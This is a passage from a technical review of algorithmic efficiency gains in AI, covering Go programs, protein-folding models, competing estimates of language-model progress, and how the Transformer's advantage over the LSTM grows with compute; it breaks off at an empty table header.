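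Compute is the hardest part to assess. The table lists the hardware used for playing, so the fall from 176 GPUs to 4 TPUs doesn't measure the change in training compute. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run produced 4.9 million games at about 0.4 seconds per move. At around 200 moves per game, a machine playing one game at a time would have needed about 12 years, so DeepMind must have used the equivalent of some 1,500 such machines. After that run, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. The version rated 5,185 trained for 40 days, played 29 million games and had a network twice as deep, which implies roughly 12 times as much self-play compute.

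### KataGo: adding parts to save compute

Hand-made parts do not always make training less efficient. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, put some back and reduced training compute about 50-fold. His program, KataGo, still started from random play and used no human games. It trained on about 27 GPUs for 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years, and surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of DeepMind's method, which had used about 74 GPU-years. DeepMind's main Go run with AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, took about 41 TPU-years.

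Four of KataGo's additions could work outside Go. The first varies the length of the search. Each game gives only one noisy result, so the value estimate benefits from many quick games, but the move probabilities benefit from long searches. KataGo therefore runs a long search on a quarter of its turns and short ones on the rest, and it trains only on the turns with long searches. The second addition makes the search try unlikely moves without training the network to copy the failed attempts. The third gives the network a summary of the whole board, and the fourth trains it to predict the opponent's reply.

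Two of KataGo's additions were specific to Go. It predicts the final score and who will own each point on the board, so a lost game shows which area the network misjudged. It also receives hand-made inputs, including whether a stone can be caught in a ladder, a forced capture that can run across the whole board. Human beginners learn about ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

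Wu removed each addition in turn in training runs of about two days. The last column shows how many times as long training must run to reach the same strength without that addition.

| Removed component | Specific to Go | Elo (full version: 1,329) | Extra training needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mix of long and short searches | No | 1,242 | 1.37× |
| Forced exploration and pruned targets | No | 1,276 | 1.25× |
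| Summary of the whole board | No | 1,153 | 1.60× |
| Prediction of the opponent's reply | No | 1,255 | 1.30× |
| Prediction of ownership and score | Yes | 1,139 | 1.65× |
| Hand-made inputs and small optimizations | Yes | 1,168 | 1.55× |

The factors multiply to about 9.1, with 3.6 from the general techniques and 2.6 from the Go-specific ones. On a logarithmic scale, knowledge of Go accounts for a little over 40% of the total. The product is only a rough guide, because gains measured by removing techniques separately need not multiply to the gain from using them all together, as Gundlach and colleagues found with Transformers. Wu thinks the product is too low, since several techniques had little effect early on and helped more as training continued, which makes them look like scale-dependent improvements.

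The ablations leave a factor of about 5.5 of the 50-fold saving unexplained. Some of it probably came from starting with a small network and enlarging it in stages, which the volunteer project Leela Zero had also done. According to Wu's compute formula, the first network needed about 1/24 as much computation per position as the last. KataGo also used shorter searches than ELF OpenGo, and the two projects had different software and infrastructure.

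Although KataGo added parts and AlphaGo Zero removed them, both trained one network on several tasks at once. AlphaGo Zero's network learned two tasks, and KataGo extended the idea with extra predictions. This made KataGo less general than AlphaGo Zero, since its ownership targets and ladder inputs would need replacing for another game. Its developers later used the saved compute to train further. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that the latest KataGo networks in 2022 had trained for over 15,000 GPU-days, compared with 513 for the original.

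### The dispute over what AlphaGo Zero showed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson had earlier debated whether a single AI system could rapidly overtake the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that the program was evidence for his view that one could.

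Yudkowsky reads Hanson as arguing that rapid gains in AI are unlikely because each field depends on a large store of specialized knowledge. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and became stronger, which Yudkowsky took as evidence that architecture matters more. The comparison with Master supports only part of this argument. Master still used human knowledge, and its better architecture and training method produced most of the gain. KataGo later showed that some knowledge of Go still saved compute.

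Yudkowsky then pointed out that one laboratory had pulled far ahead without assembling components from a broad market of specialist firms. He suggested that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, the reason was either Google's chips or DeepMind's expertise. But AlphaGo Zero's residual layers came from published research on images, and DeepMind's lead did not last long. Facebook and the Leela Zero volunteers reproduced the method, and Wu published KataGo about 16 months after the AlphaGo Zero paper.

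The next premise concerned speed. In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without any AI having to improve its own design. Yudkowsky attributed the jump to a better and simpler architecture. He mentioned the 4 TPUs but left out a major cause, the much larger amount of hardware that must have generated the training games.

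He concluded that more general AI could also improve quickly and in one place. He acknowledged that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself. But he argued that humans had the same advantage and still needed centuries.

Hanson's main objection was to this last step. Computer science already has many simple tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He counted AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, and accepted that architecture can matter a lot for them. But most practical problems require complex combinations of tools, where the details matter more than the overall design. For foom to happen, one team would have to find a last simple tool powerful enough to let it outperform everyone else across tasks as varied as those in the whole economy. Hanson thought this unlikely,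 but agreed that neither view was easy to disprove.

Hanson is right that a single game is weak evidence about the whole economy. His argument would be weaker if one simple design worked for many tasks, and language models later moved in that direction. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, made the connection to GPT-2 and GPT-3, which used a plain Transformer. That design had itself dropped the recurrence of earlier language networks. Kokotajlo also partly credited the models' success to "tons of compute", so they are not evidence for architecture alone.

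Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects gradual progress for a different reason. When many people compete on a valuable problem, someone will usually build a slightly worse system before anyone builds a very good one. Large jumps are more likely in neglected areas, where a newcomer can suddenly invest much more than anyone had before. On this view, Go was a poor guide to AI as a whole, because few groups had put serious resources into it before DeepMind.

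None of KataGo's six measured improvements exceeded a factor of 1.65, which fits Christiano's picture. But Wu combined them in one project, and the total saving was large, so small improvements need not be spread among many developers. The size of each step is therefore a separate question from how many groups share the gains, although the foom debate often treats the two together.

### SimpleFold and the limits of simplification

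Protein folding tests whether simplification works when a program cannot produce reliable training data by playing against itself. The task is to predict the three-dimensional shape into which a chain of amino acids folds. AlphaFold2, DeepMind's 2021 system, had several parts designed for this problem. It compared the protein with related sequences, since amino acids that change together during evolution are often close in space. It also kept a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids. Its triangle operations updated each pair's entry using the entries that linked the pair to every third amino acid, so the computation they required grew with the cube of the protein's length.

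*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu et al., 2025) removed all of these parts. Its model uses ordinary Transformer blocks and learns to move atoms from random positions to the folded shape. AlphaFold2 builds in the fact that rotating a protein does not change its structure, while SimpleFold has to learn this from randomly rotated examples. The table shows average TM-scores on an easier and a harder test set. A TM-score measures how well the predicted overall shape matches the actual one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

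| Model | Related sequences | Triangle operations | CAMEO22 (easier) | CASP14 (harder) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaFold2 | Yes | Yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | No | Yes | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | No | No | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | No | No | 0.803 | 0.611 |

The largest SimpleFold roughly matches ESMFold, so the triangle operations were not essential for that level of accuracy. Both models fall well behind AlphaFold2 on the harder set. Since ESMFold does so despite having triangle operations, the gap is more likely to come from not comparing the protein with related sequences than from the simpler architecture.

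SimpleFold also depends on the systems it simplifies. Its largest version trained on about 8.7 million structures, of which only around 160,000 came from experiments. Earlier models, including AlphaFold2, predicted nearly all the rest, so this is a case of distillation. SimpleFold also takes its description of each protein from ESM2, a protein language model with 3 billion parameters. As with DistilBERT, a count of SimpleFold's own training compute leaves out the compute used for these earlier models. When Wang and colleagues trained a 700-million-parameter version on increasingly large datasets, accuracy tended to rise as they added predicted structures.

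*SeedFold* (2025), from ByteDance, argues that this dependence arises because models with less built-in geometry need more examples to learn it. AlphaFold2 built the final structure with a geometric module, which AlphaFold3 replaced with a general Transformer. *SeedFold* therefore used AlphaFold2's predictions to expand its training set to 26.5 million structures, 147 times the number from experiments. AlphaGo Zero could replace human knowledge with its own games because the rules of Go determine the correct result of every game. A folding model has no such check on its own predictions, so it may still get the knowledge removed from its architecture through its training data.

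*Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (Ouyang-Zhang, Murugan et al., 2025) reports a more controlled test, which changed the main network of Boltz-1, an open model based on AlphaFold3, but kept the same training data. One version dropped triangle attention, the more computationally demanding of the two triangle operations, along with a separate set of sequence updates. It matched the original's accuracy with 34% less training time, an efficiency gain of about 1.5 times if training time is a good proxy for compute. A plain Transformer that worked only on the sequence did worse than this version at equal training time for all three model sizes. On complexes of antibodies and their targets, the plain Transformer succeeded in 8% of cases, compared with 23% for both the original and the version without triangle attention. The plain Transformer did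 slightly better on RNA, though that test had only 27 structures.

Some of AlphaFold's complexity was therefore unnecessary, but the table of pairs and the less compute-intensive triangle operation still saved training time. The plain Transformer in this test did not have SimpleFold's much larger set of predicted structures, so enough data might still close the gap. *Triangles Are All You Need* (Moradzadeh, Fauber and colleagues, 2026) reports that triangle operations are still central to most leading folding models. Its alternative keeps the three-way structure but replaces the sum over triangles with a convolution that needs less compute. It trained 2.8 times faster on average than an optimized version of triangle attention, but that figure is for the single operation, so the saving for a whole model would be smaller.

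## Language models from 2012 to 2023: the statistical estimate and its critics

In Go and protein folding, researchers could run fairly direct tests by retraining a system with one part changed. Nobody has done this for a decade of language models, so the best-known estimate of their progress comes from a regression on published results. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of roughly threefold a year. Forecasts of how quickly AI could speed up its own development have relied on this figure, though Anson Ho, the study's first author, and others now criticize it.

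### From 226 papers to one growth rate

Ho and colleagues collected about 410 models from 226 papers. Each had a perplexity score on at least one of three standard text collections, two from Wikipedia and one, the Penn Treebank, mostly from newspapers. For about 231 models, the publication date, parameter count and training set size were also available. To stop papers with many similar models from dominating the result, the main analysis used at most three models per paper, which removed about 50 more.

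Their version of the scaling law, in which effective parameters and effective data grow with the date t in years, is

L = A/(N^a × e^(pt)) + B/(D^b × e^(qt))

Only the constants A and B differ between the three text collections. The formula leaves out the irreducible loss E because these data were too noisy to estimate it precisely. Effective parameters grow by a factor of e^(p/a) a year and effective data by e^(q/b). In the main fit, b is 0.030 and q is 0.038, so effective data grows by a factor of about 3.5 a year. The estimate of p is close to zero, so effective parameters hardly grow.

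Taken literally, this means that nearly all progress came from better data or better use of it. The evidence for that split is weak. Neither p nor q differs significantly from zero on its own. When Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to resampled data, a higher p usually came with a lower q, so the estimate of total progress is more stable than the estimate of either part. Epoch AI also reports that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shift most of the gain to parameters.

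Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants of the formula and compared how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred variant gives a doubling time of 6.1 months for effective compute, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Pooling the variants gives 7.5 months, with a range of 1.7 to 22.5 months, which they round to 2 and 22. The pooled estimate is equivalent to threefold growth a year, and the rounded range to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold. Without rounding, the 1.7-month doubling time would mean more than 130-fold growth a year. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of such fast rates.

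An earlier version of the study had a narrower interval. It widened after Ho and colleagues rechecked their data, corrected errors and changed how they pooled the variants. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, later found a bug in the code, but according to Epoch AI it did not change the numbers much.

Perplexity scores from different papers are not fully comparable either. Ho and colleagues cite a case in which splitting text into word pieces instead of whole words lowered an LSTM's perplexity by 30%, and another in which undoing some text preprocessing lowered a model's perplexity by 10%. In the main estimate, a year of progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. One-off changes like these mostly add noise, but they would inflate the estimate if evaluation practices became steadily more favourable. A version of the formula that adjusts for vocabulary size gives almost the same doubling time,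 5.5 months. Longer contexts are a more serious concern. Models came to use more of the preceding text when predicting a word, and rough calculations suggest that the resulting yearly reduction in loss was 10% to 60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress.

### The 22,000-fold total

A doubling time of 7.5 months gives 14.4 doublings between 2014 and 2023, or a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues estimate that training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. Multiplying the two gives a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute, with physical compute accounting for 58% of the increase on a logarithmic scale.

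No pair of models in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, let alone 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues also looked for later models that matched the perplexity of two earlier ones with less compute. The required compute halved every 11.7 months for Megatron-LM, a large Transformer from 2019, and every 16.6 months for a later model called ALiBi. Both rates are slower than the headline rate. These comparisons use only a handful of models, but they are the closest thing in the study to a direct observation. Over nine years, these rates would give a total gain of between 90-fold and 600-fold.

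The extrapolation also assumes that a method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues later reconstructed most of the estimated total from experiments. They attributed it largely to two changes whose gains grow with compute.

Ho and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition to divide the improvement from one model to another among several factors. The table leaves out parameter efficiency, whose share was almost always zero. The 2012 RNN is a recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time, and the LSTM is a more complex network of the same kind.

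| From | To | More parameters | More data | Data efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RNN (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 16.9% | 40.4% | 43.8% |
| LSTM (2016) | Transformer (2018) | 82.6% | 0.0% | 17.9% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | 56.8% | 38.2% | 5.0% |
| Transformer (2018) | Gopher (2021) | 61.9% | 25.4% | 12.9% |
| RNN (2012) | GPT-3 (2021) | 50.2% | 26.0% | 24.4% |

Ho and colleagues attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement to scale and 5% to 40% to algorithms. As in image recognition, algorithms account for a smaller share in the later comparisons, probably because spending on compute accelerated. They found no clear sign that algorithmic progress slowed down.

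The second row shows a weakness of the method. The architecture changed completely between the LSTM and the Transformer, yet the method attributes more than four fifths of the improvement to the number of parameters. Because the formula has no term for architecture, it spreads the effect of a breakthrough over the whole decade and attributes to algorithms only the average progress for the two years between the models. When Ho and colleagues added a separate term for the Transformer, they estimated its compute-equivalent gain at 9.6 (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5), or about two years of progress at the average rate.

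### Whitfill's objection: hidden differences between developers

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, worked out how far the estimate can go wrong when some developers have better methods than others and this affects how much compute they use. He simplified the problem by assuming models so large that only the data penalty matters, and no irreducible loss. The true relationship is then

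ln L = ln B − b ln D − brt − bh

Here r is the yearly growth in effective data that comes from better methods, and h is a developer's advantage over others at the same date. The regression includes L, D and t, but h is missing from the data.

Consider models from the same date. Let v be the variance of ln D among them and c the covariance between ln D and h. If developers with better methods also use more data, the regression credits the extra data with an improvement that really came from the methods. The fitted exponent is

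b̂ = b(1 + c/v)

Now consider the trend over time. If ln D grows by g each year, ln L falls by b(g + r) each year, and the fitted formula has to reproduce that fall. So b̂(g + r̂) = b(g + r), which gives

r̂ = (g + r)/(1 + c/v) − g

If c is zero, the regression estimates progress correctly. If better methods tend to be used with larger training sets, c is positive and the estimate is too low. If they tend to be used with smaller ones, c is negative and the estimate is too high.

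Both cases are plausible. A company with good engineers may have better algorithms and a better system for collecting text. But a company with better algorithms may also stop scaling once its model is ahead, while a weaker rival has to make up the difference with more data. Whitfill ran simulations to see how large the bias could be, using the real training-set sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' dataset.

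| Correlation between better methods and more data | True yearly progress | Estimated yearly progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +0.5 | 45% | 16.5% |
| −0.5 | 45% | 93% |

The size of these errors depends on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

He also tentatively argues that the real bias is upwards. In controlled experiments, where the algorithms stay fixed, the exponent b is about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' regression gives about 0.04. The rate of progress has b in its denominator, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. Correcting it would reduce a threefold annual gain to about 13% a year. In a February 2026 essay published by Epoch AI, Ho called the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

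The factor of nine is probably too large, because it corrects only the exponent, while in Whitfill's own model the same bias also distorts the yearly trend. If b̂ is a ninth of b, then g + r is a ninth of g + r̂, and with r̂ equal to a threefold yearly gain, r is positive only if training sets grew by less than about 15% a year. The training sets of the leading models grew much faster, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two exponents. The choice of formula may explain part of it. Ho and colleagues point out that Kaplan and colleagues also held the algorithms fixed in their 2020 experiments and found that loss falls with compute at an exponent of 0.048, close to Ho and colleagues' value of about 0.05. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate and accepts that the results could differ for many other reasons.

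The general objection holds regardless of the size of the bias, and it applies equally to Erdil and Besiroglu's regression on image classifiers. More data of the same kind would not resolve it. Whitfill suggests running controlled experiments or finding something that changed developers' compute budgets without affecting the quality of their algorithms.

### Estimates from benchmark scores

Perplexity on Wikipedia articles captures little of the effect of post-training, so later estimates use benchmarks. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before models reach the top scores, so Ho, Denain and colleagues combined 38 of them in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and estimated both from 1,324 scores from 179 models. This puts models that were never tested on the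 same benchmark on a single scale. GPT-4's capability on this scale is 1.60, and GPT-5's is 2.65.

They then related capability C to training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

In this formula, b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Llama, Meta's family of open models. Each generation used a single training recipe, so differences between developers cannot bias k in the way Whitfill describes. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

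This partly avoids the selection problem but makes k depend on 12 models from one developer. The first two generations of Llama give k values of 0.18 and 0.20, and yearly gains of fivefold and fourfold. Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a yearly gain of 20-fold. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain the difference. Using the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable ones raises the central estimate from sixfold to ninefold.

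Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability differently, using the time horizon developed by the research organization METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they take humans. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, time horizon rose roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.454. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, which by this relationship corresponds to effective compute growing about 14-fold a year. If physical compute grew fourfold a year, algorithmic progress accounts for the remaining factor of about 3.4. The full calculation gives 3.5, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 37.

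Small changes in the exponent change the estimated gain a lot. In the same example, an exponent of 0.6 instead of 0.454 gives a yearly gain of 1.8-fold, and 0.35 gives more than sevenfold. The exponent comes from only two model families, and the time horizons for Qwen are estimates from other benchmarks.

Epoch AI also lists an estimate by Scher (2025), who tracked the least training compute any model had needed to reach each of a series of benchmark scores. The median estimated gain across those scores was 16-fold a year, but the estimate for one score was 30,000-fold. Scher's best guess is 20-fold a year.

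| Estimate | Measure of performance | Yearly gain | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Perplexity | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | 38 benchmarks combined | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Time horizon | 3.5-fold | 1.9 to 37 |
| Scher's best guess (2025) | Index of benchmarks | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Ho's best guess (2026) | Judgement from all the evidence | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

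The ranges overlap so much that the estimates hardly contradict one another. The ranges also measure different things. Those for the two best guesses are 80% intervals, while the one for the 38 benchmarks shows how much the result varies between Llama generations.

Much of the disagreement between the central estimates comes from dividing by a small, poorly known number. All three regressions divide the yearly improvement in performance at fixed compute by the improvement from extra compute. Because the result is an exponent, an error in the divisor has a large effect on the yearly factor. In the Llama comparison, lowering k from 0.20 to 0.12 raises the estimate from fourfold to 20-fold.

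Scher's method needs no such divisor, but it measures how quickly others catch up with an existing result. That can be much faster than progress at the frontier, partly because of distillation. Scher's figures include distilled models, which Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude. The method also picks the model that used the least compute at each score, so any model whose recorded compute is too low can determine the trend. If the first model to reach a score used an unusually large amount of compute for that score, the next one appears to show a huge advance.

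The studies also differ in what they cover. Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023 and include only pre-training. Benchmark scores also reflect post-training, and training data that developers chose with the tests in mind. Ho tries to include post-training in his guess of a 10-fold efficiency gain a year, although developers publish too little about the compute it uses to measure the trend. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of late 2024, came out almost six years apart, so 10-fold a year would make the later one about a million times more efficient. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the models look. He doubts that changes in architecture could explain such a large gain, and suspects that better data accounts for much of it.

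### Amodei's fourfold figure

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that progress was "maybe ~4x/year". He wrote that every leading company regularly finds "compute multipliers", many of about 1.2, some of about 2 and occasionally one of about 10. For comparison, he cited a rate of 1.68-fold a year from a paper his team published in 2020. That rate matches Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling time, which comes from image recognition.

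Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, doubts that algorithms alone improve fourfold a year. That rate would compound to 16,000-fold over seven years, and Byrnes reads Amodei as claiming at least 3,000-fold. He estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than 10-fold, excluding the Transformer itself and a better balance between parameters and data. He suspects that much of the rest is engineering work that others count as growth in compute.

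Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their theoretical speed during training. The company doubles the number of chips, and the figure falls to 40% because the chips spend more time waiting for one another. Engineers then rewrite the software and restore the 60%. The company might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but its training compute has doubled, and that doubling already includes the effect of the repair. Multiplying the two would give a threefold rise in effective compute when the real rise was twofold. The same double counting can happen when a new chip supports less precise arithmetic and engineers adapt the training method to use it, because the saving already appears in the chip's higher speed.

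Published figures support the idea that this kind of work mostly keeps pace with larger clusters. A reader's reply to Byrnes lists the share of their hardware's theoretical speed that developers reported reaching in training runs: 30% for Megatron-LM in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, about 40% for Llama 3.1 in 2024 and 39% for Llama 4 in 2025. The share did not rise steadily enough to supply a large yearly gain.

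Other readers objected that Amodei had given a rate for 2025 and had not applied it to the previous seven years. Byrnes changed his wording but still thinks the multipliers Amodei describes imply a very large total. Amodei also says that new hardware has the same effect as a better algorithm, and that the older figure of 1.68 did not take "efficiency and hardware into account", so a simpler explanation may be that he meant the fourfold figure to include hardware. In that case he made no mistake, but anyone who multiplies his figure by the growth in compute would count some hardware gains twice.

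### Why falling prices measure something else

The price of using a model has fallen even faster than the rates in most of these estimates. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for $0.0004 a question.

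The price of a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a score can briefly charge extra, until competitors reach it too. Part of the 13-fold figure would then reflect shrinking profit margins.

Prices can also fall while training becomes less efficient. The cost of generating each token is roughly proportional to a model's number of parameters, so developers can lower it by training a smaller model for longer. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 7 billion parameters and 144 billion training tokens reaches a loss of 2.172. A model half that size needs about 362 billion training tokens to match it. Each token it generates costs about half as much, but its training takes 26% more compute. A price index would show a twofold improvement even though no algorithm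 had changed.

*The Price of Progress* tries to separate these causes using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. If prices for models in general fall faster than prices for open-weight models, the study attributes the difference to competition. It then divides the remaining price decline by the yearly improvement in hardware to estimate algorithmic progress, shown in the last column of the table.

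| Benchmark | Total yearly fall | Competition | Hardware | Remainder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 1.15 | 1.43 | 3.2 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 2.5 | 1.43 | 3.3 |

The remainder for GPQA Diamond has a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8, and it depends on which models the regression includes. These figures use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. When the regression includes every open-weight model, the remainder is 0.85, which would mean that efficiency got slightly worse, though the interval for that estimate is also consistent with no change.

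The price per token has fallen by up to 900-fold a year in Epoch AI's data, but reasoning models generate many more tokens before they answer, so an answer can still be expensive. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running a benchmark with the best model available at each date rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year.

The remaining factor of about three is close to Ho and colleagues' threefold gain in training, and Tadepalli treats the two as agreeing. He gives the price-based figure half the weight in a pooled estimate of efficiency, because his model concerns the cost of running AI systems. Byrnes thinks the match is a coincidence and that running costs fall mainly because developers keep distilling their newest large models into small ones. One reader replied that distillation should give a single large saving, after which small models would improve only as fast as large ones.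 Byrnes answered that this is enough to keep prices falling, because as large models get better, a smaller distilled model can reach a score that used to require a bigger one.

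## From the LSTM to the Transformer: a gain that grows with compute

The regressions on published language models assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training older and newer kinds of network at a range of sizes. The assumption roughly held for improvements to the Transformer after 2017, but the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. If that trend continues up to the scale of commercial models, the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer accounts for most of the efficiency gained between 2012 and 2023, and much of that gain appeared only because developers used more compute.

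### How the two networks read text

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one token at a time and carries a fixed-length list of numbers, its memory, from each token to the next. At every step it uses the current token and its own previous output to compute three sets of values between 0 and 1, called gates. The forget gate f sets how much of each memory entry to keep, the input gate i sets how much of a new candidate entry g to add, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory to use for the prediction:

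c_t = f_t × c_(t−1) + i_t × g_t

h_t = o_t × tanh(c_t)

Here c is the memory and h is the output from which the network predicts the next token. A forget gate close to 1 leaves an entry in c almost unchanged, so an LSTM can retain information for much longer than earlier recurrent networks. But everything it retains has to fit into a memory of fixed size. The LSTM also has to finish each token before it starts the next, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 steps in a row, however many processors are available.

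The Transformer uses attention instead of reading in sequence and keeping such a memory. For each position in the text, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares a position's query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. The network can therefore use information from a word 1,000 positions earlier in a single step. Averaging ignores word order, so the Transformer also needs a position encoding, which marks each token's position.

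The whole text is already known during training, so the hardware can process all positions at once. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) consider this the Transformer's main advantage, because AI chips do many calculations in parallel. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

The figures from Gundlach and colleagues leave out two of the practical reasons for switching to the Transformer. A compute-equivalent gain measures savings in operations, so it doesn't include the time that parallel processing saves. Gundlach and colleagues also trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, which gave the Transformer little chance to benefit from long contexts.

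### Small gains from single components

Gundlach and colleagues first reverted parts of a small modern Transformer one at a time. Two results in the table concern normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network. SGD is the simplest common optimizer, while AdamW adapts the size of the training step for each parameter.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
| --- | --- |
| Normalizing before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
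| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | less than 1.05 |

They also built a "retro" Transformer with the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule of earlier models. Moving from the LSTM to this model gave a gain of about 6×. Replacing those four components with their later versions raised the combined gain only to 7.9×, well below the 21.7× expected from multiplying the separate gains.

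Some changes are hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from the literature. They used factors of about 3 for better datasets, 1.6 for better tokenizers, and about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. The product of these factors and 7.9 is about 76, far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. Either that estimate is much too high or the same changes save more compute in larger models.

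### Why the gap widens

Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 11.2 million. They used the same web text for both and put equal effort into tuning the learning rates. They also turned off dropout, which older LSTMs needed to prevent overfitting on small datasets. Removing it lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9, which made the comparison fairer to the LSTMs.

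At a target loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer. At a lower target loss, it needed 29 times as much. By contrast, the modern and retro Transformers improved at almost the same rate as each other as compute grew. The same was true of Transformers trained with Adam (a close relative of AdamW) and those trained with SGD.

A gap like this widens whenever two methods follow power laws with different exponents. Let E be the irreducible loss, which Gundlach and colleagues set at 1.9, and suppose that the old and new methods have the losses

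L_old = E + p × C^(−α)

L_new = E + q × C^(−β)

The new method matches the old one with compute C/f, where f is the compute-equivalent gain, so

q × (C/f)^(−β) = p × C^(−α)

and solving for f gives

f(C) = (p/q)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out, so the gain is the same at every budget. If β is larger than α, the gain grows without limit as C increases.

Suppose that α is 0.06 and β is 0.09, which is close to the 0.094 that Gundlach and colleagues report for their Transformers. The gain then grows with the cube root of compute. The table starts from a gain of 8.

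| LSTM compute (FLOP) | Gain | Transformer compute for the same loss (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁵ | 8 | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10¹⁸ | 80 | 1.25 × 10¹⁶ |
| 10²¹ | 800 | 1.25 × 10¹⁸ |

The same formula implies that the LSTM is better at very small compute budgets, below about 2 × 10¹² FLOP in this example. Sanderson and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models that found LSTMs more efficient than Transformers at small scale.

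### Kaplan's rule and its correction

Another gain that grew with compute came from correcting a mistake about how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues concluded that, for a compute budget C, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27. By that rule, a developer with ten times as much compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that both should grow as C^0.5, or about 3.2-fold each for the same increase in compute.

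Under Kaplan's rule, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies a model's size relative to the optimum by 10^0.23, or 1.7. The two rules give the same model size at some budget within the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested. The gain from switching therefore shrinks as compute approaches that budget and grows beyond it, so it does not follow a single power law. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the gain stays below a factor of 10 for most budgets between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁴ FLOP.

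Several well-known models were trained on far fewer tokens per parameter than Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. The last column below shows how many times more compute each model used than a well-balanced model would have needed to reach the same loss, calculated with the corrected scaling-law constants of Besiroglu and colleagues.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute used relative to the best split |
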